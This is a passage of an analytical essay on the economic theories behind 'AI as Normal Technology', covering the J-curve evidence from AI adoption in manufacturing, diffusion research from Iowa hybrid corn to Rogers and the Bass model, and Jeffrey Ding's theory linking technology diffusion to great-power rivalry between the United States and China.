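The 44% figure warrants caution. Plants whose managers reported no lack of expertise had an AI index only 0.083 standard deviations higher than the rest, and labour productivity about 6% lower. To estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, the method multiplies the productivity difference, and any error in it, by about twelve. Perhaps managers who notice what their staff cannot do also run better factories, which would explain some of the gap without AI. McElheran and colleagues checked for such problems in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where managers' answers did not predict AI use. The answers did not predict productivity there either, which is reassuring.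 Still, the losses of 1–2% are a safer guide to the typical plant.

The data support the downward part of the J better than the upward part. Among firms that survived to 2021, those that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster over the four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5%. It was also associated with an additional 0.3% growth in labour productivity, much less than the initial loss of about 2%, although the two figures measure productivity differently. The sample is also favourable because it includes only survivors. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains overtake the losses, and they warn that their estimates of later growth are probably too high.

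The dip does look like a result of reorganisation. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short run. The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old. Many of these had dropped practices that used to work, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that this accounted for about half of the older plants' productivity loss. Young firms and firms trying to expand into new markets did better. The loss was smaller and statistically uncertain at plants making a steady flow of a few products, which suits software that learns from repetition.

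McElheran and colleagues think they have mostly found real disruption rather than the measurement error in the original J-curve. Their evidence is closer to Helpman and Trajtenberg's first phase than to the table above, except that the disruption comes from old and new ways of working interfering with each other, as well as from people moving to other tasks. Disruption and measurement error probably overlap, since a worker who spends a month setting up a machine-vision system also lowers that month's measured output.

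All of this happened before companies began using generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play". That is surely true of a camera system that has to be trained to spot defects on a production line. But an employee can open a chatbot in a browser without consulting anyone, and may well work faster the same day. Studies of customer support and programming, which McElheran and colleagues cite as narrow settings, have found such gains. It is less clear that a firm benefits much from these gains until it changes how it uses the time saved.

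### Objections to the concept

In 2008 the economic historian Alexander Field asked whether economic history needs the concept of a general-purpose technology. He thought scholars applied the criteria too loosely, and that focusing on a few great inventions drew attention away from the many other advances that raise productivity. His research on the American economy in the 1930s describes progress across many industries, from chemicals to transport.

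Critics are right that the term is loose. One list of candidates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite includes electrification, mass production and the factory system. Mass production is a way of organising work, and in David's history it is one of the changes that allowed electric motors to raise productivity. If a complement to one general-purpose technology can count as another, it is hard to say which of them caused the growth, or when to start measuring the delay.

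The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested the best-known example, electricity, in 2004. If electricity prompted innovation in many other fields, patents in those fields should cite electrical inventions. Moser and Nicholas examined how later patents cited those that American companies had received in the 1920s. Electrical inventions did not have the unusually broad influence that the theory would suggest, and chemical inventions scored higher on some measures.

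This is a problem for the theory, but a smaller one than it seems, because patents record inventions and much of what electricity made possible could not be patented. A factory owner could put machines in the order of the work or add a skylight without citing a motor patent. The citations also come from many decades later, when engineers may have taken the basic electrical inventions for granted. The test casts doubt on the claim that electricity set off an exceptional wave of invention in other industries, but it provides little evidence about whether factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity.

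Another problem is that people usually call a technology general-purpose only after it has transformed the economy, as steam, electricity and computers did. The famous cases therefore leave out technologies that seemed just as promising but stalled, as well as useful ones that paid off quickly and left no delay to explain. An average delay calculated from those cases would cover only technologies that succeeded and were slow enough to attract attention.

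Economists applied the label to AI early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called it a "potential" general-purpose technology in 2018, and McElheran and colleagues note that economists, including Bresnahan, are still debating whether it will become one. McElheran and colleagues use the framework anyway because it draws attention to the difficulties of early adoption. This seems sensible, because researchers can check plant by plant whether a technology needs complementary investments, as they did with AI in manufacturing, whatever the technology is called.

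### What the theory implies about time

In all three models, the payoff depends on complements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that if firms did not have to change how they work, a new general-purpose technology would raise output immediately. The change is gradual in their model because a firm that invests faster has to give up more and more output for each additional unit of investment, so it cannot quickly copy a successful competitor.

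None of the models implies a delay of any particular length, and the same equations would work with a delay of three years. For Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, the delay depends on how well the makers and users of a technology can anticipate one another. For Helpman and Trajtenberg, it depends on how many compatible inputs the economy needs and how many people it can spare to develop them. The historical cases that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention range from about a generation for electrification to half a century for the technologies of the British industrial revolution, but these are observations about particular technologies.

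In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the benefits of AI depend on complements and that these benefits will take decades to arrive. The theory supports the first assumption and fits the essay's point about feedback from users to developers. The factory evidence is also consistent with the first assumption. For the second, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the precedents of electricity, computers and the internet, and on separate arguments about safety, law and the speed at which organisations change. Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not strengthen those arguments about how long the benefits will take.

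The theory partly conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that faster AI research would bring AI's effects forward only a little. In the two-way feedback that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe, a better technology makes complementary investment more profitable, so firms should do more of it, sooner. Rapid improvement can also delay that investment, because a firm may prefer to wait for next year's version before reorganising around this year's. The essay's position is right if the scarce complements are things like new laws and trust, which better models do little to provide. It is weaker where the missing complements are procedures, training materials or software to connect AI to a company's records, because AI can now produce much of that itself. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, people have to leave production to build the complements, which reduces output in the first phase. If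 AI did part of that work, output would fall less and the phase could be shorter.

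## What does diffusion research say about how new technologies spread?

Diffusion research is about who adopts a new technology, when, and why others wait, while theories of general-purpose technologies are mostly about what firms must do to benefit from one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they adapted their four stages from diffusion research, which began in anthropology and reached economics and marketing through studies of how Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn.

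### Where the stages come from

Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, found that economists, who usually credit Joseph Schumpeter with the sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, are largely mistaken. Schumpeter's theory of business cycles treated innovation as the main source of economic change. He separated invention, which he considered an intellectual act of no importance to economics, from innovation, a firm's decision to put something new to use. But he used the word "diffusion" only once and did not study how innovations spread through society. He described rivals copying the first firm and then went straight to the effects on the economy. Jeremy Bentham had already drawn a similar distinction between invention and innovation in the 1790s.

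Godin traces the sequence to a dispute among anthropologists over why distant societies had similar tools and customs. Some thought that different societies invented the same things independently, while others thought that each thing was invented once and then spread. In 1923 Clark Wissler put the two processes in order, with diffusion following invention. Economists published similar sequences from about 1950, and Edwin Mansfield's 1968 version became a convention. It is unclear whether the economists borrowed the idea from anthropology.

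Mansfield used "diffusion" to mean firms replacing old equipment with new. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to mean a change across society, which is closer to how anthropologists and sociologists used it. But several anthropologists also believed that people alter whatever they borrow. Bronisław Malinowski called diffusion "always a readaptation". A sequence in which invention comes first and diffusion follows leaves out these alterations, and later critics of diffusion theory had to reintroduce them.

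### Hybrid corn

The most famous case in diffusion research is hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. Farmers have to buy new seed every year because they cannot save good seed from the harvest. According to Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, hybrid corn left the experimental stage in about 1927, and little more than ten years later practically every farmer in Iowa used it. Yet some farmers had started ten years or more before others.

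To find out why, the sociologist Bryce Ryan sent a research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in two communities, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In their 1943 article, Ryan and Gross reported that few farmers adopted the seed early, many in the middle years and few late, so a graph of new adopters per year was bell-shaped. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. One weakness of the evidence is that farmers had to remember decisions they had made up to a decade earlier.

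*How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a later Iowa report, put the average gap between hearing about hybrid seed and using it at seven years. Farmers also started cautiously, and almost none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time.

The economist Zvi Griliches looked at the same crop from further away. Instead of asking which farmer went first, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some states and districts were so far ahead of others. In almost every area the share of corn land under hybrid seed rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Griliches described this S-curve with a logistic function:

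P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of land under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The slope, b, sets how fast the share changes, and a sets when the change starts. With a ceiling of 100%, the share takes four years to go from 12% to 88% if b is 1, and eight years if b is 0.5.

Griliches explained all three differences largely by profit, and set out the argument for a wider audience in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960):

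- **Start.** Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality, and seed companies went first to places where farmers planted a lot of corn. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their corn land in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948.
- **Speed.** Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn wherever farmers grew them. A gain of 20% is worth ten bushels on an acre that yields fifty, but only four on an acre that yields twenty, so farmers on good land switched faster.
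- **Ceiling.** In the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids paid only on the better or irrigated land, and growth stopped at 30–60%.

Rural sociologists objected that Griliches had left out beliefs, habits and social contacts. Griliches replied that these might well determine which farmers adopted first, but varied too little between regions to explain the regional differences in adoption. He added that the social and economic explanations were hard to separate, because poor people tended to live where the corn land was poor.

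How long adoption takes depends a great deal on the size of the area. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, reports that hybrid corn went from 0.7% to 99.5% of Iowa's corn land between 1933 and 1943. In the United States as a whole, it went from 0.1% in 1933 to 96% only in 1960. National adoption can therefore take decades even though each place changes quickly once it has a product that suits it.

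Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, found something similar in the spread of electric motors through urban transit, printing and papermaking. The long waits came from the technical difficulty of applying motors to particular jobs. Once engineers had solved a problem, the industry generally electrified fast. Some of what looks like slow diffusion is therefore slow innovation, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of making usable products. Their separation of the stages helps to show this, but it also weakens the claim that users' habits and organisations set the pace. Southern farmers lagged in 1940 because nobody had yet bred good hybrids for them, not because they were slow to change their habits.

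### Rogers's synthesis

Everett Rogers, who had studied rural sociology at Iowa State, combined the corn study with research on many other innovations in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He treated diffusion as a communication process in which news of something people see as new spreads through a social system over time.

Rogers sorted adopters by how early they acted. Innovators are the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority the next 34%, the late majority another 34%, and laggards the last 16%. These percentages follow from how Rogers defined the groups. He drew the lines one and two standard deviations from the average adoption date on a bell curve, so the shares are roughly the same for any innovation that follows such a curve. Research on the people in each group found that earlier adopters tended, for example, to have more education, higher social status and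 wider contacts.

Rogers also listed five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads, all judged as potential users see them:

- **Relative advantage:** how much better it seems than what people already use.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits their values, needs and existing practices.
- **Complexity:** how hard it seems to understand and use, which slows adoption.
- **Trialability:** whether they can test it on a small scale.
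- **Observability:** whether they can see the results when other people use it.

Hybrid corn was easy to try, since a farmer could plant a few acres, and the neighbours could see how it did.

### Two explanations of the S-curve

When a graph of new adopters per year is bell-shaped, a graph of total adopters to date is S-shaped. Researchers have explained this pattern in two quite different ways.

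In contagion models, people adopt after contact with others who already have. Mansfield gave Griliches's curve this justification in 1961. At first few people can pass on the news, and by the end few remain to hear it, so adoption is fastest in the middle. The best-known version is an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate of adoption at that time. Since 1 − F(t) is the share still to adopt, the left side is roughly the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so now. On the right side, the coefficient p represents influence from outside the group, such as advertising, and stays constant. The coefficient q represents the influence of existing adopters, which grows with their number.

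Suppose 1,000 farmers will all eventually adopt a seed, with p = 0.02, q = 0.4, and figures updated once a year. In the first year, there are no adopters to imitate, so 20 farmers (2%) buy the seed. In the second year, each remaining farmer's chance of buying it is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 2.8%.

| Year | Adopters at start | Chance that each remaining farmer adopts | New adopters | Adopters at end |
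|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.4% | 64 | 198 |
| 9 | 478 | 21.1% | 110 | 588 |
| 13 | 856 | 36.2% | 52 | 908 |

The pressure to adopt keeps rising, but the number of new adopters each year stops growing after the ninth year because too few farmers remain who haven't adopted. If p is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve, but then nothing in it accounts for the first adopter.

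Threshold models assume that each potential adopter already knows about the technology and waits until adopting it is profitable. Paul David developed this approach in the 1960s to explain why Midwestern farmers took so long to buy mechanical reapers, and returned to it in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003).

A reaper cost the same however much grain a farmer grew, but it saved wages on every acre. Suppose it costs $30 a year to own and saves $0.75 an acre. It pays on any farm with more than 40 acres of grain, so a farmer with 35 acres is better off without one. If harvest wages rise and the saving becomes $1 an acre, the threshold falls to 30 acres and that farmer buys one. In David's account, smaller farms crossed the threshold because wages rose relative to the cost of the machine and because the reaper improved, with a design Cyrus McCormick patented in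 1845. If a few farms are very large, most are medium-sized and a few are tiny, a steadily falling threshold reaches a few farms at first, then many, then a few again, so adoption follows an S-curve.

David showed that several models with different mechanisms produce the same logistic curve, so we cannot infer from its shape why people waited. The reason matters to anyone who wants to speed adoption. If farmers lack information, the remedy is advertising, demonstration plots and respected neighbours. In the Bass example, doubling p to 0.04 would bring the seed to half the farmers in the seventh year instead of the ninth. But a farmer who already knows that the machine would lose money needs a lower price, cheaper credit or a better machine instead. Detroit Edison's 1905 offer to factories addressed both problems, because lending motors reduced the cost and free engineering help supplied the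 knowledge.

Hybrid corn seems to have needed both promotion and a real advantage to spread. Griliches assumed that hybrids were clearly better from the start, but Sutch points out that none of Griliches's sources for the 15–20% advantage covered 1932–36, when the first farmers adopted. Sutch uses reports of field trials in Iowa to argue that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. Early buyers were responding largely to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. The drought of 1936 then showed that one experimental hybrid survived dry weather much better than ordinary corn. Seed sales rose, and the companies used the money to breed varieties that also did better in normal years.

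In this account, persuasion came first and helped create the profit that was supposed to explain adoption, which neither simple model allows for. Most adoption decisions probably involve a similar mix of persuasion and profit. *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, a review by Nelles, Salihu and colleagues for the British government's research funder, covered cases from gas lighting to gene editing and found that firms rarely decide on a single consideration.

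### Do technologies spread faster than they used to?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is "not even clear" whether diffusion is faster today than in the past. The largest historical comparisons come from the economist Diego Comin and several co-authors. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies.

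The lag varies widely between technologies. The blog post *technologies and their diffusion* (2018) summarizes estimates that put the average at 130 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, and 29 years for synthetic fibre, which dates from 1931.

A country that has started using a technology may still use it very little, however. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore separated the lag before first use from the intensity of use for 25 technologies. A graph in *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots phone calls relative to the size of the economy in countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The lines look roughly like copies of one curve, sitting further to the right where the telephone arrived later (a longer lag) and lower where people used it less even after many years (a lower intensity).

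Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they eventually used them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a later version that covers 139 countries, still models lags and intensity separately. A World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including some for computing and sustainable energy. It reports an average lag of 41 years and estimates that developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

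This evidence supports one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, that counting people who have tried a technology exaggerates its spread. For the telephone and many other technologies, the gap between first use and heavy use could be wide, and earlier arrival did not lead to equally intensive use.

But technologies do arrive sooner than they used to. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that differences between countries in the level of use shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Because this result measures use, it is harder to dismiss as reflecting only first trials. It is in some tension with the divergence that Comin and Mestieri report, though the first study measures how fast gaps close and the second measures the level of use each country reaches in the long run.

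None of these studies quite tests the essay's claim. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long an economy such as the United States takes to go from first use to deep use, while Comin and the others mostly compare countries. Neither a short lag in Pakistan nor light use of the telephone in Malawi shows whether American firms now reorganise faster than they used to. The 45-year average is not a forecast for AI either, since it covers many poor countries and goes back to the age of sail. On this evidence, "not even clear" is defensible for deep use within rich countries but too cautious for the arrival of technologies around the world.

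### Criticisms of the theory

Diffusion researchers have tended to assume that innovations are always improvements. David notes that Griliches and the rural sociologists agreed that hybrid corn was superior from the day it appeared. They disagreed only about whether profit was the right measure. On that assumption, people who refuse an innovation must be ignorant or stubborn, and "laggard" is not a neutral word for them. Sutch's field trials suggest that an Iowa farmer may have been right to keep planting ordinary corn in 1935.

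Researchers have also mostly studied successes. Ryan studied hybrid corn because nearly everyone had adopted it, and Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies. Such studies can show how long successful technologies took to spread, but they provide much less guidance about a new one, which may stall at a tenth of its market or disappear.

Robinson, Borrás and Boon (2024), in *Reimagining Diffusion*, review two further criticisms of Rogers's theory, that it assumes an innovation stays the same as it spreads and that it neglects how the surrounding society changes in response. Users often modify a technology to suit their circumstances, and makers then build those changes into the product. Hybrid corn also changed as it spread. Sutch cites field trials that planted varieties released between 1934 and 1989 side by side, in which yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre with each year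 of release. The farmers of 1960 had adopted a different product from the one sold in 1935, and needed synthetic fertiliser and tractors to get the most from it. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the worst of this problem because the innovation and diffusion stages in their account feed back into each other.

The S-curve is also much better at describing the past than at predicting the future. For example, two technologies might each start with 1% of their market and have the same slope in the logistic equation, 0.7 a year, but have ceilings of 100% and 30%. After two years they would have 3.9% and 3.7%, a difference too small for a survey to detect reliably. After ten years they would have 92% and 29%. A forecaster needs to know the ceiling but can learn little about it from the early data.

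Griliches wrote in 1960 that the ceiling was "not unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. Looking back at the corn study later, Griliches also acknowledged that the logistic curve treats time as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the equation rises because years pass, whatever happens to prices or the product. The curve may not fit at all when researchers measure how much people use a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies did not spread logistically by that measure. One likely reason is that hybrid seed can cover at most 100% of the corn land, while the number of phone calls has no such limit.

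### What the essay keeps, adds and drops

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the finding that people do not use something just because they can get it. They argue that even if a company releases an AI product free to everyone on the same day, people will need time to change their routines and learn to avoid the risks. The Iowa farmers' seven-year delay between hearing about a seed and planting it is a good precedent, although the lack of a suitable product can also cause a delay, as it did for Griliches's southern farmers.

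"AI as Normal Technology" adds limits on diffusion that the older research largely left out. Farmers could adopt hybrid corn without anyone's permission, and they bore most of the loss if it failed. A hospital that uses AI to decide on treatment puts patients at risk, so regulators oversee such uses. The essay cites the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and predicts that diffusion will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

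Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that law can also speed up adoption. They credit clear federal rules in 2016 with a rapid rise in registered drones in the United States, and they say a 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce. Most of their proposals for spreading AI, such as better training, open government data and clearer liability, would lower the cost or risk of adopting it. Those proposals make sense if firms are waiting until AI is profitable, as in a threshold model. AI literacy is the main proposal that would also suit a contagion model.

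The essay drops Rogers's adopter types and almost everything about communication. It distinguishes tasks by how much harm an error could do, but does not say which people or firms will adopt first, or how they will influence the rest. It therefore omits the part of the theory that explains why adoption speeds up. Learning, safety testing and reorganisation can explain why adoption stays low for years, but not why it then accelerates. In the Bass example, the seed takes five years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 78%, although neither the seed nor the farmers have changed. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that later adoption will be slow.

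## How did a theory of great-power competition come to support the view?

Diffusion research can explain why farmers in Iowa planted hybrid corn years before farmers in Alabama. Jeffrey Ding studies how such differences affect great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains on its rivals by spreading a new technology more widely through its economy than they do, even if one of them invented it. The book is about the balance of power between nations and has little to do with whether AI might escape human control. Ding is nevertheless one of the very few writers Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence.

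### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Scholars of international relations have usually explained the rise of great powers with leading-sector theory, the view that nations rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. As Ding (2021) described the mechanism in an Oxford doctoral thesis, a breakthrough creates a new industry, and the country that dominates it collects monopoly profits while the industry grows. The usual examples are British cotton textiles, German chemicals and, in 1980s forecasts, Japanese electronics. The political scientist Daniel Drezner wrote that great powers became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a line quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book.

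Leaders who believe this theory will try to make the next breakthrough first and then keep it from rivals. Ding thinks American and Chinese leaders have both treated AI this way.

Ding's alternative concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that most of the economy can use. It differs from leading-sector theory on these points:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
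| When the main gains come | Soon after the invention | Over decades, as use spreads |
| What puts a country ahead | Innovating first and keeping others out | Adopting more widely than rivals |
| Where growth happens | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| What governments should pay for | Basic research and exceptional scientists | Broad technical education |

A small productivity gain across many industries can add more to a country's output than a large gain in one. Suppose a new industry produces 4% of a country's output and doubles its productivity in ten years. With the same workers and machines, national output rises by 4%. If a rival raises productivity by 10% in industries that produce 70% of its output, its national output rises by 7%. A defender of leading-sector theory could answer that a dominant industry also expands by exporting and helps its suppliers grow, so settling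 the question requires historical evidence.

Ding uses "great power" to mean a country whose economy is both large and efficient. He focuses on economic strength because governments can convert it into military strength and influence.

### Why ordinary engineers matter

Ding explains differences between countries mainly by how they train people. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in 2023, he pointed out that people remember James Watt, but economic historians have put more weight on the technical literacy of Britain's ordinary mechanics and machinists. Foreigners could copy Watt's engine, but every mill or mine that wanted one needed somebody nearby who could install it, adapt it to the work and repair it.

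Ding calls the education and training that produce such people "skill infrastructure". Examples include the night lectures British workers attended at mechanics' institutes and, later, American degrees in computer science. A new general-purpose technology often needs a new branch of engineering, as mechanisation, electrification and the computer all did. Ding thinks countries with flexible, decentralised universities tend to develop that branch sooner.

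Teddy Collins, a former White House science official who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, suggested that willingness to redesign workplaces was separate from skill. Ding agreed that the distinction was fair but prefers to study skills because they apply across industries, whereas vested interests are hard to measure and vary by industry. This choice is reasonable for comparing countries, but it doesn't show that training matters more than reorganisation. Paul David's history of the electric factory gives reorganisation the larger role, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor.

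### Three industrial revolutions

Between about 1780 and 1840, Britain overtook the Netherlands and France. Ding attributes the steep rise in British industrial output and total factor productivity to the gradual spread of iron machinery and factory methods through many industries. Under leading-sector theory, Britain pulled ahead because of its early dominance in cotton textiles, in which British inventors had introduced the spinning jenny and the water frame. Britain should then have pulled ahead soon after these inventions, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the steep rise in output and productivity began only decades later.

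The timing is weaker evidence than it first seems, because cotton was a small industry when the jenny appeared, and even a very successful small industry takes a long time to raise a national average. A rise in productivity across many industries, not mainly in cotton, would be stronger evidence, but economic historians have long disagreed about whether that happened.

The second case runs from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain in economic efficiency and Germany did not. German firms led the world in chemicals, and Germany had some of the best research institutions. According to leading-sector theory, Germany should have benefited most. Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead through the spread of machine tools that could make interchangeable parts. Manufacturers used them for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. The United States also had land-grant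 universities, which taught practical mechanical engineering across the country and not just at elite institutions.

This case counts against leading-sector theory more clearly than the British one, because the country with the celebrated industry did not come out ahead. But other explanations are still possible. For example, American manufacturers had a much larger home market than German ones, which made it easier to profit from mass-producing identical parts.

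Ding's account also differs from the one about electric motors, although both concern American factories at around the same time. The big productivity gains from electric motors came in the 1920s, too late to explain an American lead before 1914, so Ding has to credit machine tools, which had been spreading for much longer. That may well be right, but several general-purpose technologies were available at the time, and a historian who knows how the contest ended can pick the one that fits.

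Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory predicted an outcome that did not occur. In the 1980s, Japanese firms won large market shares in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. A poll late in the decade found that more Americans were worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan's total factor productivity reached about 90% of the American level but stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that computers spread less widely through the Japanese economy, partly because Japan had excellent computing departments at a few universities but trained too few software engineers overall. American companies could also hire many engineers from abroad.

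Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation. The political scientist David Kang raised a more basic objection, that Japan had far too few people ever to match the American economy. He made it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, published in the journal *Asia Policy* that October. Ding replied that Japan had been a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at around 85% of the American figure, and its total GDP reached 71%.

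These two percentages must use different exchange rates. Ding estimates that Japan had about half as many people as the United States. If each person produced 85% as much as an American, Japan's economy would have been about 43% as large as the American one, not 71%. The higher figure presumably reflects the very strong yen at the time. So Kang has a point about size, and Japan's failure to become the largest economy is weak evidence for or against either theory. Its failure to catch up in productivity is stronger evidence, since a small population doesn't prevent that. But a financial crisis can also hold back productivity, and Japan had one just as its progress stalled.

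### How far three cases can go

Three cases cannot separate all the possible causes of a country's rise. Britain, the United States and Japan differed from their rivals in population, resources, financial systems, politics and luck, as well as in how they trained engineers. Ding did compare the theory with two explanations besides leading-sector theory: that countries innovate when they face a foreign threat, and that different kinds of capitalism favour different kinds of innovation. These comparisons help, but they don't make up for the small number of cases.

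Ding therefore added a statistical test of one link in the argument. It covers countries well beyond the great powers and examines whether training in software engineering goes together with wider use of computers. In the *Asia Policy* reviews, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen explained that Ding uses the histories to trace the mechanism inside particular countries and the statistics to show how widely it applies. They considered this mix of methods a major strength of the book.

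The test can support the step from skills to adoption. It provides much less support for the step from adoption to power, because most countries were never competing to be the leading economy. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because companies that buy a lot of computers need programmers, which encourages universities to train them, and rich countries can afford both the computers and the training.

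Wei and Solingen also wanted Ding to specify in advance which kinds of institution work. Otherwise anyone can look at a country where a technology spread and conclude that its training must have been good. Ding conceded that the book doesn't identify exactly which arrangements make a training system effective. He replied that effective systems serve the same function in each case, which is to give many people the engineering knowledge that a particular technology requires. That makes the theory easier to apply to the past than to the future, since a government that knows only the function can't tell whether to fund night classes or degrees.

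Drezner raised a similar objection in the *Asia Policy* discussion. He agreed that scholars had focused too much on leading sectors, but said nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have transformed the economy. Ding pointed to researchers who look for early signs, such as by counting how many different classes of patent mention a technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also cites a study of job advertisements which found that machine learning was more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. These methods can show that many industries are interested in AI, but not whether most of them will benefit from it.

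### China's diffusion deficit

A country can be very good at research but bad at putting the results to use. Ding's example is the Soviet Union, which did well on the usual measures of scientific strength, such as research spending and the number of science graduates. But its planned economy was poor at spreading new methods between enterprises, and it never computerised on the American scale. American analysts who looked mainly at research overestimated the Soviet Union.

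Ding believes analysts are making the same mistake about China. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a commission advising the US Congress that its latest annual report had mentioned "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. To measure the two separately, he divided the relevant indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on each indicator, into two groups. For example, the quality of a country's top three universities counted towards innovation, and the links between its businesses and universities counted towards diffusion. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group.

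| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China was almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind in diffusion. Ding (2024) made the full argument for a scholarly audience in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*.

The United States also ranks worse on diffusion, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the choice of indicators. A country with a billion people can more easily have three outstanding universities, or three companies that spend heavily on research, than a country with five million, so measures that count only the top three favor large countries on innovation. This affects both China and the United States, so it can't explain why China's gap is more than twice as wide. The average ranks are therefore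 better for comparing the two countries than for judging either one alone.

China also trailed the United States on more direct measures of use. American firms averaged a cloud computing adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. Ding attributes some of this gap to policy. Censorship and rules that keep data inside the country made foreign cloud services hard for small businesses to use, and large state-owned companies worried about the security of storing data elsewhere. China did build out some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments and high-speed rail.

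Skilled people were scarcer in China as well. Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He set the bar low to measure how widespread competent teaching was, not how many star researchers each country had.

Nearly all of these figures date from 2017 to 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT. They are good evidence that China was slow to adopt earlier digital technology, but much weaker evidence about AI now, especially since many Chinese companies have released models that anyone can download and adapt. In Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether this enthusiasm for open models might finally be closing the gap.

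### What Narayanan and Kapoor took from Ding

"AI as Normal Technology" cites Ding's book in three places. The first citation, in the introduction, apparently supports the remark that people have adopted past technologies slowly and unpredictably. The paper cites the book again, along with an essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, for the claim that general-purpose technologies spread over "decades, not years". In the policy section, Narayanan and Kapoor credit Ding with showing that countries differ widely in their capacity to diffuse innovations, and that this greatly affects their power and growth. They then argue that governments should help AI spread, because its benefits are not guaranteed.

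Ding's work contributes most to this last argument. The history of electrification in one country shows that a technology can take a long time to pay off, but not whether better policy would have made much difference. Ding compares countries that had access to much the same technology but got different results from it. If the capacity to diffuse technology varies between countries, governments can probably improve it.

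Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals also overlap with Ding's, although they don't say they took theirs from him. Ding recommends community colleges that train people to apply AI, and advisory centres that help small businesses adopt it. His proposals focus more narrowly on technical skills than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which also cover the law, the electricity grid and support for people who lose work.

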